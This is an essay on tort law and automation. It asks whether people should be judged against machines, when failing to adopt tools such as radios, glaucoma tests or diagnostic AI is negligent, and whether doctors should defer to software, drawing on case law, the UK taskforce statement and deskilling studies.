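The Louisiana Court of Appeal refused to judge a driver by a machine's reactions in a case about a 1954 accident. On a rainy January afternoon, Elfriede Arnold was crossing a street in New Orleans with a newspaper over her head. Henry Reuther had just turned into the street at about 15 miles an hour. Either his car hit her or she walked into its side, and she was seriously injured.

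Her lawyers conceded that she had been careless, which would normally have defeated her claim. They relied on the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a careless claimant could still win if the defendant had a final chance to prevent the accident. They calculated from the car's speed, its stopping distance and a driver's reaction time that Reuther could have stopped two or three feet short of her. In *Arnold v. Reuther*, Judge Janvier (1957) replied that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and cannot detect danger like a radar machine. The court made some allowance for human frailty and found that Reuther could have done nothing to avoid the accident.

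At 15 miles an hour a car covers 22 feet a second, so two or three feet is about a tenth of a second. The lawyers had already allowed for a human reaction time, so they were demanding a flawless human performance from Reuther. The court refused to require that, and it would have had even less reason to require a machine's performance.

The decision is still a weak precedent against Abbott. Reuther could not have used a driverless car in 1954, so the proposed rule would excuse him. The judge did not have to decide whether someone who chooses to drive when a safer machine is available deserves the same allowance. If Reuther made the same turn today in a car that could have driven itself and would have stopped, he would be at fault under the machine comparator. Mrs. Arnold's own carelessness would still reduce her damages in most states.

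### Standards that some people cannot meet

Abbott replies that negligence law has never accepted a person's best efforts as an excuse. Mrs. Weston, the learner driver, could not have driven like an experienced motorist. He also cites *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), in which a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the man liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped, and suggested that people with such infirmities should not drive. Abbott argues that the same rule should apply to an above-average driver who becomes below average because of computers. He grants that this may seem unfair to the driver, but thinks it more unfair to leave a victim without compensation for an accident that a robot would have prevented.

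The victim's injuries are the same in both cases, but Holmes justified the objective standard by what neighbors need to be able to expect of one another. The 77-year-old fell below what any pedestrian could expect of a driver. A driver who reacts a second slower than software still meets that expectation as long as most cars have people at the wheel. If most cars were driverless, pedestrians would come to rely on cars stopping almost at once, and the human driver would be the unusual danger, as the old man was in 1919. Holmes's argument therefore supports holding people to the machine's level once machines are normal. Abbott would do it as soon as machines are safer and affordable, which could be years earlier.

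Unlike a standard most people can meet, one that nobody can meet does not separate careful drivers from careless ones. If a child appears 110 feet ahead and no human could stop in time, the attentive driver and the one looking at her phone are both found negligent. Drivers would still have a financial reason to be careful, since careful ones would have fewer accidents to pay for. But Abbott himself describes negligence as allowing victims to recover only for "socially blameworthy conduct", and the attentive driver has done nothing blameworthy. A legislature that wanted her to pay could make her strictly liable without calling her careless.

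Courts have also declined to require exceptional courage. *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, an article on driverless cars, quotes Judge Carlin, who had to decide whether a New York taxi driver was careless when he jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber. Carlin wrote that the law places on the ordinary man "no duty of emulation" of heroes. Unlike a driverless car's performance, a hero's act at least shows that a person can do it.

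### Precautions that people forget

Nobody fully meets the present standard of care either. In 1988 the law professor Mark Grady explained why by separating precautions that people take once from those they have to remember repeatedly. De Mot and Depoorter turned his theory into a mathematical model in *Technology & Torts* (2010), where they call these durable and nondurable precautions. A clinic buys a dialysis machine once and it lasts for years, but somebody has to connect it properly to each patient, check it regularly and maintain it. The machine keeps alive patients whom kidney disease would once have killed, but it exposes them to the risk that a nurse will forget one of these steps.

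They give the example of a nurse who has to check a machine 500 times, at a cost of $100 a check. If the nurse misses a check, there is a 2 percent chance of harm costing $100,000. Four hours of training, costing $5,000, would make the nurse remember 99 percent of the time. Twenty hours, costing $25,000, would make the nurse's memory perfect. The expected costs are:

- with four hours of training, $5,000 + $49,500 for checks + $10,000 for harm = $64,500
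- with twenty hours, $25,000 + $50,000 for checks = $75,000

In De Mot and Depoorter's model, learning to remember every check takes more training than it is worth, so a sensible nurse trains for four hours and still forgets roughly five checks. Yet courts treat each forgotten check as negligent, because making it would have taken little effort given the risk. De Mot and Depoorter call such areas of negligence law "pockets of strict liability". They also suggest that liability can make lapses more likely, since a doctor who worries about checking one machine every ten minutes may forget another. Their figures are invented, and they do not test the model on real accidents.

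New technology can therefore make more accidents count as negligent while making people safer. Grady (2009), in *Unavoidable Accident*, calls this a paradox of negligence law. Safety technology reduces the number of accidents that nobody could have avoided, but it also gives people more precautions to forget. Software that assists a radiologist could have this effect, because each warning it shows her is one more thing she can overlook. A driverless car has the opposite effect on its passenger, who no longer has to remember to check the blind spot at every lane change.

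Courts already hold people liable for lapses that no sensible amount of effort would eliminate, which answers part of the objection that nobody could meet a machine's standard. But the nurse could have made any one of the forgotten checks, whereas the driver could not have stopped within 110 feet at that speed. Liability for lapses also gives people a reason to prepare better. *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (2014) treats the care a person takes at a given moment as partly a matter of luck, and focuses on what the person did to improve the odds, such as concentrating on the road or preparing for an operation. Concentrating helps a driver react sooner, but not as fast as software.

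The law is also more lenient in practice than in theory. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, finds that American judges often let juries forgive routine lapses, such as an unchecked blind spot, a sponge left inside a patient or the wrong drug from a pharmacist. In a 2016 California case, the jury forgave a driver who failed to give way and hit the side of another car, and the appeals court ordered the injured claimant to pay the driver's court costs. Juries that forgive avoidable mistakes may be reluctant to hold people liable for mistakes they could not have avoided.

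### Paying to do it by hand

Strict liability makes sense when the aim is to change whether or how people do something. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that negligence is poorly suited to this because people who take reasonable care pay nothing for any harm they still cause.

Suppose that a careful driver's accidents cost other people $600 a year, and that a driverless car's would cost them $100. If the driver is never negligent, he pays none of the $600. If driving himself is worth $300 a year more to him than riding, he keeps driving, even though this costs other people an extra $500. If he had to pay for the harm he caused, and the driverless car's maker had to pay for the harm its car caused, he would switch. Someone who valued driving at $800 a year more than riding would keep driving and pay, and people as a whole would be better off than if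 he switched.

Abbott wants roughly this result. He would not use tort law to ban human driving, because driving has other benefits, such as freedom and autonomy. People who value these highly could keep driving at their own risk, and he expects rising insurance premiums to persuade many of the rest to stop.

*Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) argues that locomotives and other powerful machines led American courts to replace an older form of strict liability with negligence. Human driving could move from negligence to strict liability without courts measuring drivers against machines. American law imposes strict liability for an activity if it is highly dangerous even when everyone takes care and is not in common use. Driving is now too common to qualify, but if only a few enthusiasts still drove by hand, on roads where every other car was driverless, a court could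 treat them more like people who use explosives.

The victim's own choices matter too. The Restatement provisions in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability* make people strictly liable for harm done by animals they know to be abnormally dangerous, but not to someone who came near the animal to get some benefit from it. By analogy, strict liability for working by hand suits a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the driver's decision to drive, better than a patient who insisted on a human doctor and got one.

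Holding people liable for not using a machine is unfair if they had no real chance to use one. Abbott would therefore not hold defendants to the machine's standard if no machine could do the task at the time, if none was available to them, if the machine was too expensive, or if there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring one. A perfectly safe car that cost $1 million would not change the standard for ordinary motorists. The claimant would have to prove that using the machine was practicable.

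These exceptions bring back a difficulty that the objective standard was meant to avoid. A surgeon may be able to afford a new car with self-driving software when a cleaner cannot. If a court looks at each defendant's finances, the standard varies from one driver to another, which is what Tindal objected to in 1837. If it asks only whether the average motorist could afford the car, the cleaner can be held liable for being too poor to buy it. Employees are in a similar position, since a radiologist cannot buy software for her hospital and a delivery driver does not choose the van. It would be fairer to hold the employer liable, which made the choice and is generally liable for its employees' negligence anyway.

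### When the machine would have done worse

Comparing people with a machine can also lower the standard of care. Suppose a machine finds faint tumors but misses some obvious ones. A radiologist who overlooks one of those obvious tumors because he is tired is negligent today. If a court asked only what the machine would have done, his patient would lose, because the machine would have missed the tumor too.

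A court could avoid this by requiring the radiologist to match whichever would have done better on each scan, a competent colleague or the machine. But then he would be liable for missing any tumor that either would have found. The machine also falls short of that standard, and only a hospital that uses both can come close to it.

Abbott considers the alternative of keeping the reasonable person as the comparator and asking whether that person would have used the machine. The driver who hit the child at 110 feet would then be negligent for driving at all rather than for failing to stop. He accepts that this would fit existing law better but rejects it because it could punish people where the machine is worse. Suppose a driverless car is ten times safer than a person in general, but only half as safe on ice. A driver skids on black ice where any competent driver would have skidded. If driving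 herself was unreasonable because the car is safer in general, he says, she would be liable even though the car would probably have crashed too.

But a claimant also has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. If the driverless car would probably have skidded on the same ice, the driver's decision to drive herself made no difference, and the claim fails. The claim against the driver who hit the child at 90 feet fails for the same reason. At 110 feet she is liable under either rule if she could easily have let the car drive. But under the alternative rule, the court faults her for a choice she was free to make, and she can defend herself by showing that she had a good reason to drive.

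## When failing to use a better machine is negligent

Under the alternative that Abbott rejected, the comparator is still a competent person, and the question is whether that person would have used the machine. If competent people now use it, someone who works without it may fall short of reasonable care. This duty to adopt a better tool when one is available demands less than Abbott's rule. A radiologist has to use the software or have a good reason not to, but she doesn't have to be able to spot everything it detects.

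Long before AI, courts imposed duties to use much simpler equipment. It is hard to decide when such a duty begins, because new equipment is always rare at first and courts mostly judge people by what others in the same line of work do.

### Radios on tugboats

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next morning a gale blew up, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank. The trial judge found that the tugs should have carried radio receivers, which would have picked up a storm warning in time for them to take shelter. The tugs' owner appealed, and the Second Circuit decided the case in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

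The owner lost even though tug companies did not usually supply radios. Only one line did. The others left it to their crews, and the crews' own sets on these two tugs were out of order. Whitney's *Economics 319* reprints Judge Learned Hand's reasoning that a suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well if someone maintained it, and gave the barges great protection. Common practice is usually prudent, Hand wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and the courts have the last word on what prudence requires. The dispute was technically about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but Hand decided it by asking what a prudent owner would have supplied, and lawyers have cited him on negligence ever since.

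Hand weighed the same factors that he put into a formula 15 years later. The burden of supplying radios was small, the possible loss was large, and the probability was high enough because March gales are common on that coast. The one line that supplied radios helped the claimants, because it showed that a tug company could afford them and make them work.

### A glaucoma test for young patients

The professional standard has never protected tug companies, and courts are much slower to tell doctors that their whole profession has lagged. The most famous case in which a court did so concerned Barbara Helling, who saw her two ophthalmologists repeatedly in the 1960s about eye irritation, which they attributed to her contact lenses. One of them, Dr. Carey, first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the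 optic nerve, often without symptoms until the damage is irreversible. She had only a small area of central vision left. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

Experts on both sides testified that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40. About one person in 25,000 in that age group had glaucoma, against two or three in every hundred older people. The jury found for the doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington overturned the verdict and held that the doctors had been negligent, leaving only the amount of damages for a new trial. The judges quoted Hand's point that a whole calling may lag in adopting new devices. They stressed that the test was simple, fairly cheap and harmless, required no judgment to give, and would have caught a devastating disease in time. Their only answer to the rarity of the disease in young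 people was that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

That reply ignores probability, which Hand's formula includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test costs $5, and that 2 percent of healthy young patients have high readings that take another $50 of tests to rule out glaucoma. The burden is then $6 a patient, or $150,000 for the 25,000 people who must be tested for one to benefit. If early treatment would save that patient's sight, testing is worthwhile when a missed case does the patient more than $150,000 of harm. Losing most of one's sight at 32 is surely worse than that, so the court may well have reached the right result. But if the test cost $50, the threshold would be about $1.3 million, and the answer would be much less obvious.

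Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless, since they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was in effect imposing strict liability, because an innocent patient should not have to bear the loss when a simple test could have prevented it.

The state legislature responded in 1975 with a statute requiring patients to prove that a doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning that others in the profession possess. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the Supreme Court of Washington held that *Helling* had survived the statute, since doctors may possess more skill than they ordinarily use. Few courts in other states have followed *Helling*.

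Software that reads scans has some of the features that persuaded the court, since running it on a scan the hospital has already taken is harmless and may be cheap. But a radiologist who sees a warning still has to judge whether the patient needs a biopsy, and some of the resulting biopsies will be unnecessary.

### How far the 2024 restatement moves from custom

American courts can now draw on a more moderate rule. In 2024 the American Law Institute, the body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers that publishes the Restatements, approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. The restatement defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances.

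Under the older rule, a doctor who did what most doctors did was not negligent. Under the restatement, common practice is still important evidence, but a jury can find that it is not competent. Suppose that 70 percent of radiologists read scans without software out of habit, although most of them agree that a competent reading now includes it. The older rule would protect those radiologists, but the restatement might not.

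Even after this change, the standard comes from what medical providers regard as competent, so judges may not do as the Supreme Court of Washington did and simply weigh the costs and benefits themselves. A restatement also isn't binding in a state until that state's courts adopt it.

### Monitors that the hospital had not bought

Courts can also impose a duty to use a better machine without overruling a profession, if the profession has already started using it. LaVerne Thompson had elective surgery under general anesthesia at the Washington Hospital Center in November 1987. Her family alleged that the anesthesia staff had put her breathing tube into her esophagus, which leads to the stomach, instead of her windpipe. Nobody noticed in time, and lack of oxygen left her with catastrophic brain damage. The family blamed the hospital for not supplying a capnograph, which measures the carbon dioxide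 in a patient's breath. Lungs give off carbon dioxide steadily and the stomach does not, so the monitor reveals a misplaced tube within a few breaths.

The jury found the hospital liable, and the hospital appealed. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals considered whether a reasonably prudent hospital of its kind, following national standards, would have supplied the monitor in 1987. Cass (1991), in *From the Literature*, reports that the court upheld the verdict on the testimony of a medical expert and of the hospital's own chairman of anesthesiology. The chairman had asked the hospital to buy the monitors and warned that it would fail to meet the national standard of care without them.

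There was evidence that prudent hospitals already had the monitors, so the court did not have to say that anesthesiologists had been slow to adopt them. The jury needed only enough evidence to conclude that a prudent hospital would have had one, even if some hospitals did not.

A claim over missing AI is more likely to follow this pattern than *Helling*. A patient's lawyers would look for hospitals that had installed the software, a professional society that recommended it, and emails showing that the head of radiology asked for it and the finance office refused. The hospital could hardly call the software unproven if its own specialists had wanted it. The claim would also be against the hospital, because it decides what to buy. In *Helling* the doctors were liable, but they already had the instrument and had not used it on a young patient.

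### The UK taskforce's three examples

English lawyers have the most direct guidance on AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology, published a *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce. Its drafting team consulted experts including Ryan Abbott, but did not adopt his proposal to measure people against machines.

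According to *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, in Legal Futures, the taskforce's test is whether a reasonable person of similar seniority in the same field ought to have used AI for the task. The answer depends on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent people in the field do. The taskforce reasons that AI in a professional's hands is a tool, so courts should treat a failure to use it as they would a failure to use any other tool.

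Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples of people who might be liable:

- a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumors and available at a reasonable cost
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which people could not practically check one by one
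- a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents

The auditor is the easiest case. An auditor without AI would leave most of a million transactions unchecked, rather than check them all more slowly or less accurately. The auditor could still argue that checking a sample, as auditors have long done, was enough, and expert evidence would have to show whether it still is.

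The solicitor only has to raise the possibility, and the client then decides. Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* quotes the lawyer Caroline Hearn, who expects that failing to use AI to review documents could in time lead to claims against lawyers. Doctors have a similar duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, but under *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court's 2023 decision on what doctors must disclose, professional opinion determines which alternatives count as reasonable. A doctor who thinks AI reading is not yet a reasonable alternative would not have to mention it if responsible professional opinion supported that view.

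The radiologist's case is harder to reconcile with existing law. The example covers the system's effectiveness and cost, which are the factors in Hand's formula, but not what other radiologists do. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist who works without the system is not negligent if a responsible body of radiologists does the same. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) resolves the conflict through *Bolitho*. *Bolam* remains central, but the radiologist may be open to criticism if the decision not to use the system does not withstand logical analysis.

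Whether it is negligent not to use a better machine can change over time. A hospital that declined breast-screening software in 2022 could have said that it was waiting for a large randomized trial, and results from the Swedish trial have since come out. The hospital could still point out that the trial's fall in interval cancers might have been due to chance, or that its own patients differ from the Swedish women. If later studies resolved those doubts, the hospital would need better reasons for declining, even if many other hospitals still didn't use the software.

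The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI liability*, questions the idea more generally, arguing that professionals should use their own judgment to choose between tools when several can do a job properly. It infers from the radiologist example that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. That limit is sensible, but it does not help the radiologist much, since missing a tumor that another method would have found can greatly affect the patient.

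### Proving that the machine would have helped

The Legal Statement is not binding. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that nobody should rely on it in any particular circumstances. But English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, on cryptoassets and smart contracts, and they may well adopt this one.

No court appears to have found a professional negligent for not using AI. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts. In 2018, an Ontario judge reduced the legal costs that a winning party could recover and remarked that AI would have shortened its lawyers' preparation, but he was not deciding whether the lawyers had been negligent.

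A patient who sued over missing software would also have to prove that using it would have made a difference. Clyde & Co expect this to be difficult if nobody can recreate what the software would have produced. But the evidence may be unusually good for scans, because the hospital normally still has the image and an expert can run the software on it to see whether it flags the tumor. The taskforce suggests that experiments of this kind could fill gaps in the evidence. No such experiment is possible when the complaint is that the hospital failed to call in a doctor.

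The expert would have to use the version on sale at the time, since a later one might find a tumor that the earlier one missed. If the software gives different answers each time, the expert could run it 100 times. A court that works on the balance of probabilities would probably be satisfied if the software flagged the tumor in 80 of those runs but not if it did so in only 30, even though the patient lost a real chance. The patient would also have to show that a competent radiologist would have acted on the warning and that earlier treatment would have helped.

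### Why better statistics may not be enough

Berz argues that a machine's statistical superiority cannot create a duty to use it. A doctor may know that a system was right in 92 percent of test cases without knowing whether those patients resembled her own. She also has to compare the system with herself, not with the average doctor. Accuracy figures also leave out the work of putting the system into use. The English health service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and treats 20 of them as legally necessary. Hospitals also have to train staff and connect the software to their existing systems.

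Berz therefore proposes that a duty to use an AI tool should arise only under three conditions:

- **Approval.** Regulators must have cleared the tool for this use. A doctor who used an unapproved device would risk being negligent for that reason alone, so a court cannot require her to use one.
- **Endorsement.** An institution with the expertise to evaluate the tool must have recommended it. The main example is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and equipment are effective and worth their cost to the health service.
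- **Transparency.** The doctor must be able to find out, before using the tool, what it is for, what data its makers trained it on and where it performs badly.

Berz adds that the patient must have given valid consent, which includes knowing about the AI when it plays a meaningful part in the diagnosis.

Once a tool meets these conditions, Berz would expect doctors to use it or explain why they did not. A doctor could say that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside the group it was designed for, or that the patient refused. General unease about AI would not be enough. This extends how English courts already treat clinical guidelines, where following one is usually strong evidence of reasonable care and a doctor who departs from one has to give a reason.

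These conditions make liability much more predictable, because a doctor can look up whether NICE has endorsed a tool. They also protect patients from software that does well in its maker's tests but fails on a ward. Chau, Spuur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Malpractice in the machine age* that this risk can itself lead to negligence claims. But endorsement takes time. No institution had told tug companies to carry radios, and ophthalmologists' own standards did not call for testing young patients, so the defendants in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Helling* would have won under a similar rule.

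If software would prevent one late diagnosis in every 2,000 scans, and a country reads 2 million scans a year, a two-year wait for endorsement would lead to 2,000 late diagnoses. None of those patients could sue under Berz's approach unless a court found the decision to do without the software illogical. But if the software turned out to be worse than it looked, the wait would have spared many other patients from harm.

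The case for requiring endorsement is much stronger for an individual doctor than for a hospital group. A doctor has neither the time nor the data to evaluate software, whereas a large hospital group can run it on 10,000 of its own old scans with known outcomes and count the mistakes. The defendants in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Washington* were organizations that chose what equipment to buy, so it was reasonable to expect them to find out what was worth buying. A court could accept Berz's condition for doctors and still hold a hospital liable for ignoring strong evidence from its own tests.

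The comparison with the individual doctor also matters less for a hospital, which chooses software for all its radiologists, few of whom will outperform it. It matters less still when the software is a second reader. Even an excellent radiologist misses some tumors, and the software is worth using if it catches some of those without too many false alarms.

### Can anyone fill in Hand's formula?

Berz also argues that Hand's formula cannot support a duty to use opaque software. Nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case without access to the software's data, design and settings, so "the economic model stalls". Berz concludes that the law cannot require people to use something they cannot meaningfully evaluate.

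The formula requires less than this. Researchers can estimate P, the probability of harm, by counting harms with and without the precaution. A trial that randomly assigns patients to radiologists with or without software measures the difference in harm directly, even if nobody can explain how the software works. The formula also uses the risk as it appeared before the accident, when the hospital did not know which patients had tumors, so an average is the right figure as long as it comes from patients like the hospital's own.

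Berz has a stronger argument about that last condition. A figure from Sweden may not hold in a hospital with different scanners and a different population. P is then uncertain, and the hospital has to allow for the possibility that the software is worse than its reputation. But the hospital can reduce the uncertainty by testing the software on its own scans, and the cost of testing becomes part of B.

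Most of the cost of software is fixed, so the duty to use it can depend on a hospital's size. Suppose a system costs $200,000 a year to license, check and maintain, plus $1 a scan. In every 2,000 scans, it prevents one late diagnosis that would have cost the patient $100,000, and it raises no extra false alarms. The expected harm it prevents, P × L, is then $50 a scan.

| | Scans a year | Burden per scan | Benefit per scan | Negligent without it? |
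|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large screening center | 20,000 | $11 | $50 | Yes |
| Small clinic | 2,000 | $101 | $50 | No |

The small clinic would need about 4,100 scans a year to make the system worth buying, but it may be able to get the same benefit more cheaply by sending its scans to the large center. If that cost $15 a scan, the burden would fall below $50, and the clinic would be negligent if it neither bought the software nor sent the scans away. Courts already expect doctors to refer patients for tests they can't do themselves, so a small or poor hospital's duty may be to refer patients to one that has the machine.

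Cost also limits what a court can expect of publicly funded hospitals. The $200,000 may come out of a fixed budget that would otherwise pay for two nurses, who might prevent more harm than the software does. Hand's formula accounts for this if B includes what the hospital gives up as well as what it spends. But courts are badly placed to compare software with nurses, which is one reason to rely on bodies like NICE that consider cost across a whole health service.

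### Drugs that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. A doctor who refused to prescribe an effective drug only because nobody could explain how it works would have a weak defense. If doctors can prescribe a drug without such an explanation, it is not obvious why they should need one to use software.

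Berz answers that a doctor need not know the details of a drug trial because she can rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, whereas the approval of AI tools gives no comparable assurance. This is a good reason to be cautious about many current tools. But the objection is to weak testing, so better testing would answer it even if the software were no easier to understand.

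*From Optional to Obligatory*, an earlier version of the argument on the Oxford Law Blogs, gives another reason. To assess an AI tool, a doctor has to compare its performance with her own judgment, which she does not have to do with a drug. But doctors sometimes have to make a similar comparison with ordinary treatments. When a patient could have either a drug or an operation, the surgeon's own success rate should affect the choice. Surgeons estimate that rate from their past operations, and radiologists could measure their own accuracy in the same way.

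Software differs from drugs in one way that supports Berz's transparency condition. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a program may work less well with a new scanner or after an update. Doctors therefore need the equivalent of a drug label, which describes the patients in the trials, who should not take the drug and what can go wrong. They can act on a label without knowing the drug's chemistry. The drug comparison supports requiring transparency if that means information of this kind.

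Berz distinguishes a duty to use a tool from a duty to follow its output. For a duty to follow the output, the use must be lawful and suitable for the patient, and an institution must have endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the software reached its conclusion about this patient, for example because it highlighted the part of the scan that influenced it. Berz says that a recommendation can't readily create a duty to comply if the doctor has no way to question it. This further condition is harder to defend by comparison with drugs.

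No drug meets that condition, since none comes with an explanation of why it should work for a particular patient. But prescribing a drug doesn't require a doctor to weigh her own diagnosis against a conflicting one. A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan that the software has flagged has to decide whether she or the software is wrong, and she cannot tell from the software's accuracy in a trial whether this flag is a false alarm.

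## When a professional must follow the machine's advice

Once a hospital has bought diagnostic software and its radiologist has run it on a scan, both have met any duty to adopt it. But the radiologist may see nothing on a scan that the software has flagged. A duty to defer would require her to call the patient back for tests even though she thinks the software is wrong.

Evidence for using software, such as the Swedish screening trial, does not show that doctors should always follow its advice. But software may achieve nothing if doctors consult it and then ignore what it recommends. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which some physicians could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, while working through written cases. Physicians with access to the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily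 explain. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers.

In other experiments that Sánchez reviews, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a mistake, and even doctors trained in AI's limits followed bad advice. Berz would impose a duty to defer only where the doctor can understand why the software reached its conclusion. But even without such a duty, doctors may start deferring because they fear being sued.

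### Why fear of lawsuits favors deferring

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, two law professors and a computer scientist, assume that diagnostic software has become demonstrably better than doctors. They ask what would then happen to American malpractice law.

They expect courts to require the software fairly quickly, as happened with x-rays. In 1910 a Washington court excused a failure to x-ray an injury because doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted the same failure as enough evidence of negligence to support a claim. Software could spread even faster, since a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere instead of installing a machine.

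Once following diagnostic software is standard practice, a doctor who overrules it takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". If she overrules it and the patient dies, the family's lawyer can show that the software was right and usually is. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can say that she relied on the best diagnostician available. A doctor with a good reason to disagree therefore has a strong incentive to keep it to herself.

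Financial pressure works in the same direction. A hospital that pays for both software and radiologists has added a cost, which it can recover only by employing fewer radiologists. Those who remain must review more scans with less time for each, but they are still liable for the mistakes they miss. Froomkin and colleagues expect that doctors will eventually refuse to work this way, or that insurers and hospitals will decide the software is reliable enough to work alone.

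By then, few students would choose the specialty and few hospitals would train them. This could also harm the software. In 2019 developers mostly trained diagnostic systems on images that panels of specialists had labeled. If a manufacturer brings out a sharper scanner, a radiologist can read the new images almost at once, but the software has to be trained on a new set of labeled images, and there may be too few radiologists left to label them. The old software could supply the labels if patients were scanned on both machines. Taking two images is easy with photographs of skin, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to extra radiation.

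The danger grows if software also chooses the treatment. Suppose it consistently mistakes one disease for another, so every patient with the first disease gets the treatment for the second. The hospital's records then contain no patients with the first disease who received the right treatment, so nobody can learn from them that it works better. Froomkin and colleagues argue that nobody could be confident that software in such a closed loop would stay as good as it was when doctors handed over to it, or that it would keep improving, though they do not claim that it must get worse.

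The weakest step in this argument is the prediction that specialists will disappear. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but they call his view extreme. They note that in the 2017–18 round, American radiology programs attracted their highest share of applicants since 2010. Developers can also label scans using what later happened to the patients instead of specialists' opinions. A health service with a cancer registry already collects these outcomes. Froomkin and colleagues reply that matching scans to outcomes takes a lot of work and many years.

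Outcome data cannot establish whether the software recommended the best treatment, because a registry has no record of how patients would have done on a drug they did not receive. Researchers would have to run trials in which some patients receive a treatment other than the software's choice, and a hospital worried about liability would be reluctant to take part.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

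The best-known evidence of lost skill is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after four clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by 31 percent.

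The researchers did not randomly assign anyone, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The extra work may have left doctors more tired or hurried.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

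| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. Some of their gain seems to have lasted, but most of it disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors. Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24 percent or risen by as much as 12 percent. The fall in the Polish study could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 percent, so a modest loss of skill would fit both studies. The Norwegian trial has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experienced doctors may never have come to depend on software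 that did not help them.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need to do more to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy. The Association of American Medical Colleges finds little evidence so far that AI will cause widespread loss of skill.

Some doctors doubt that the loss of skill would matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Eric Poon of Duke Health is more worried, and says everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there.

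Chehade's example shows that a profession can safely lose a skill if a better technique replaces every use of it. Software cannot replace every use of diagnostic skill, because doctors need that skill to notice when the software is wrong. Froomkin and colleagues argue that a doctor who acts on a clearly ludicrous diagnosis from the software would be negligent, possibly grossly so, even if everyone relied on it. Doctors can recognize such a diagnosis only if they have learned to diagnose patients themselves.

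### Requiring both

Froomkin and colleagues consider several ways to keep doctors involved. A tax on diagnostic software could pay for a small corps of expert radiologists to check the machines, label new images and help in emergencies. But deciding how many experts to employ would be hard, and patients would bear the cost. A law that excused doctors for not using the software would deprive patients of better diagnoses.

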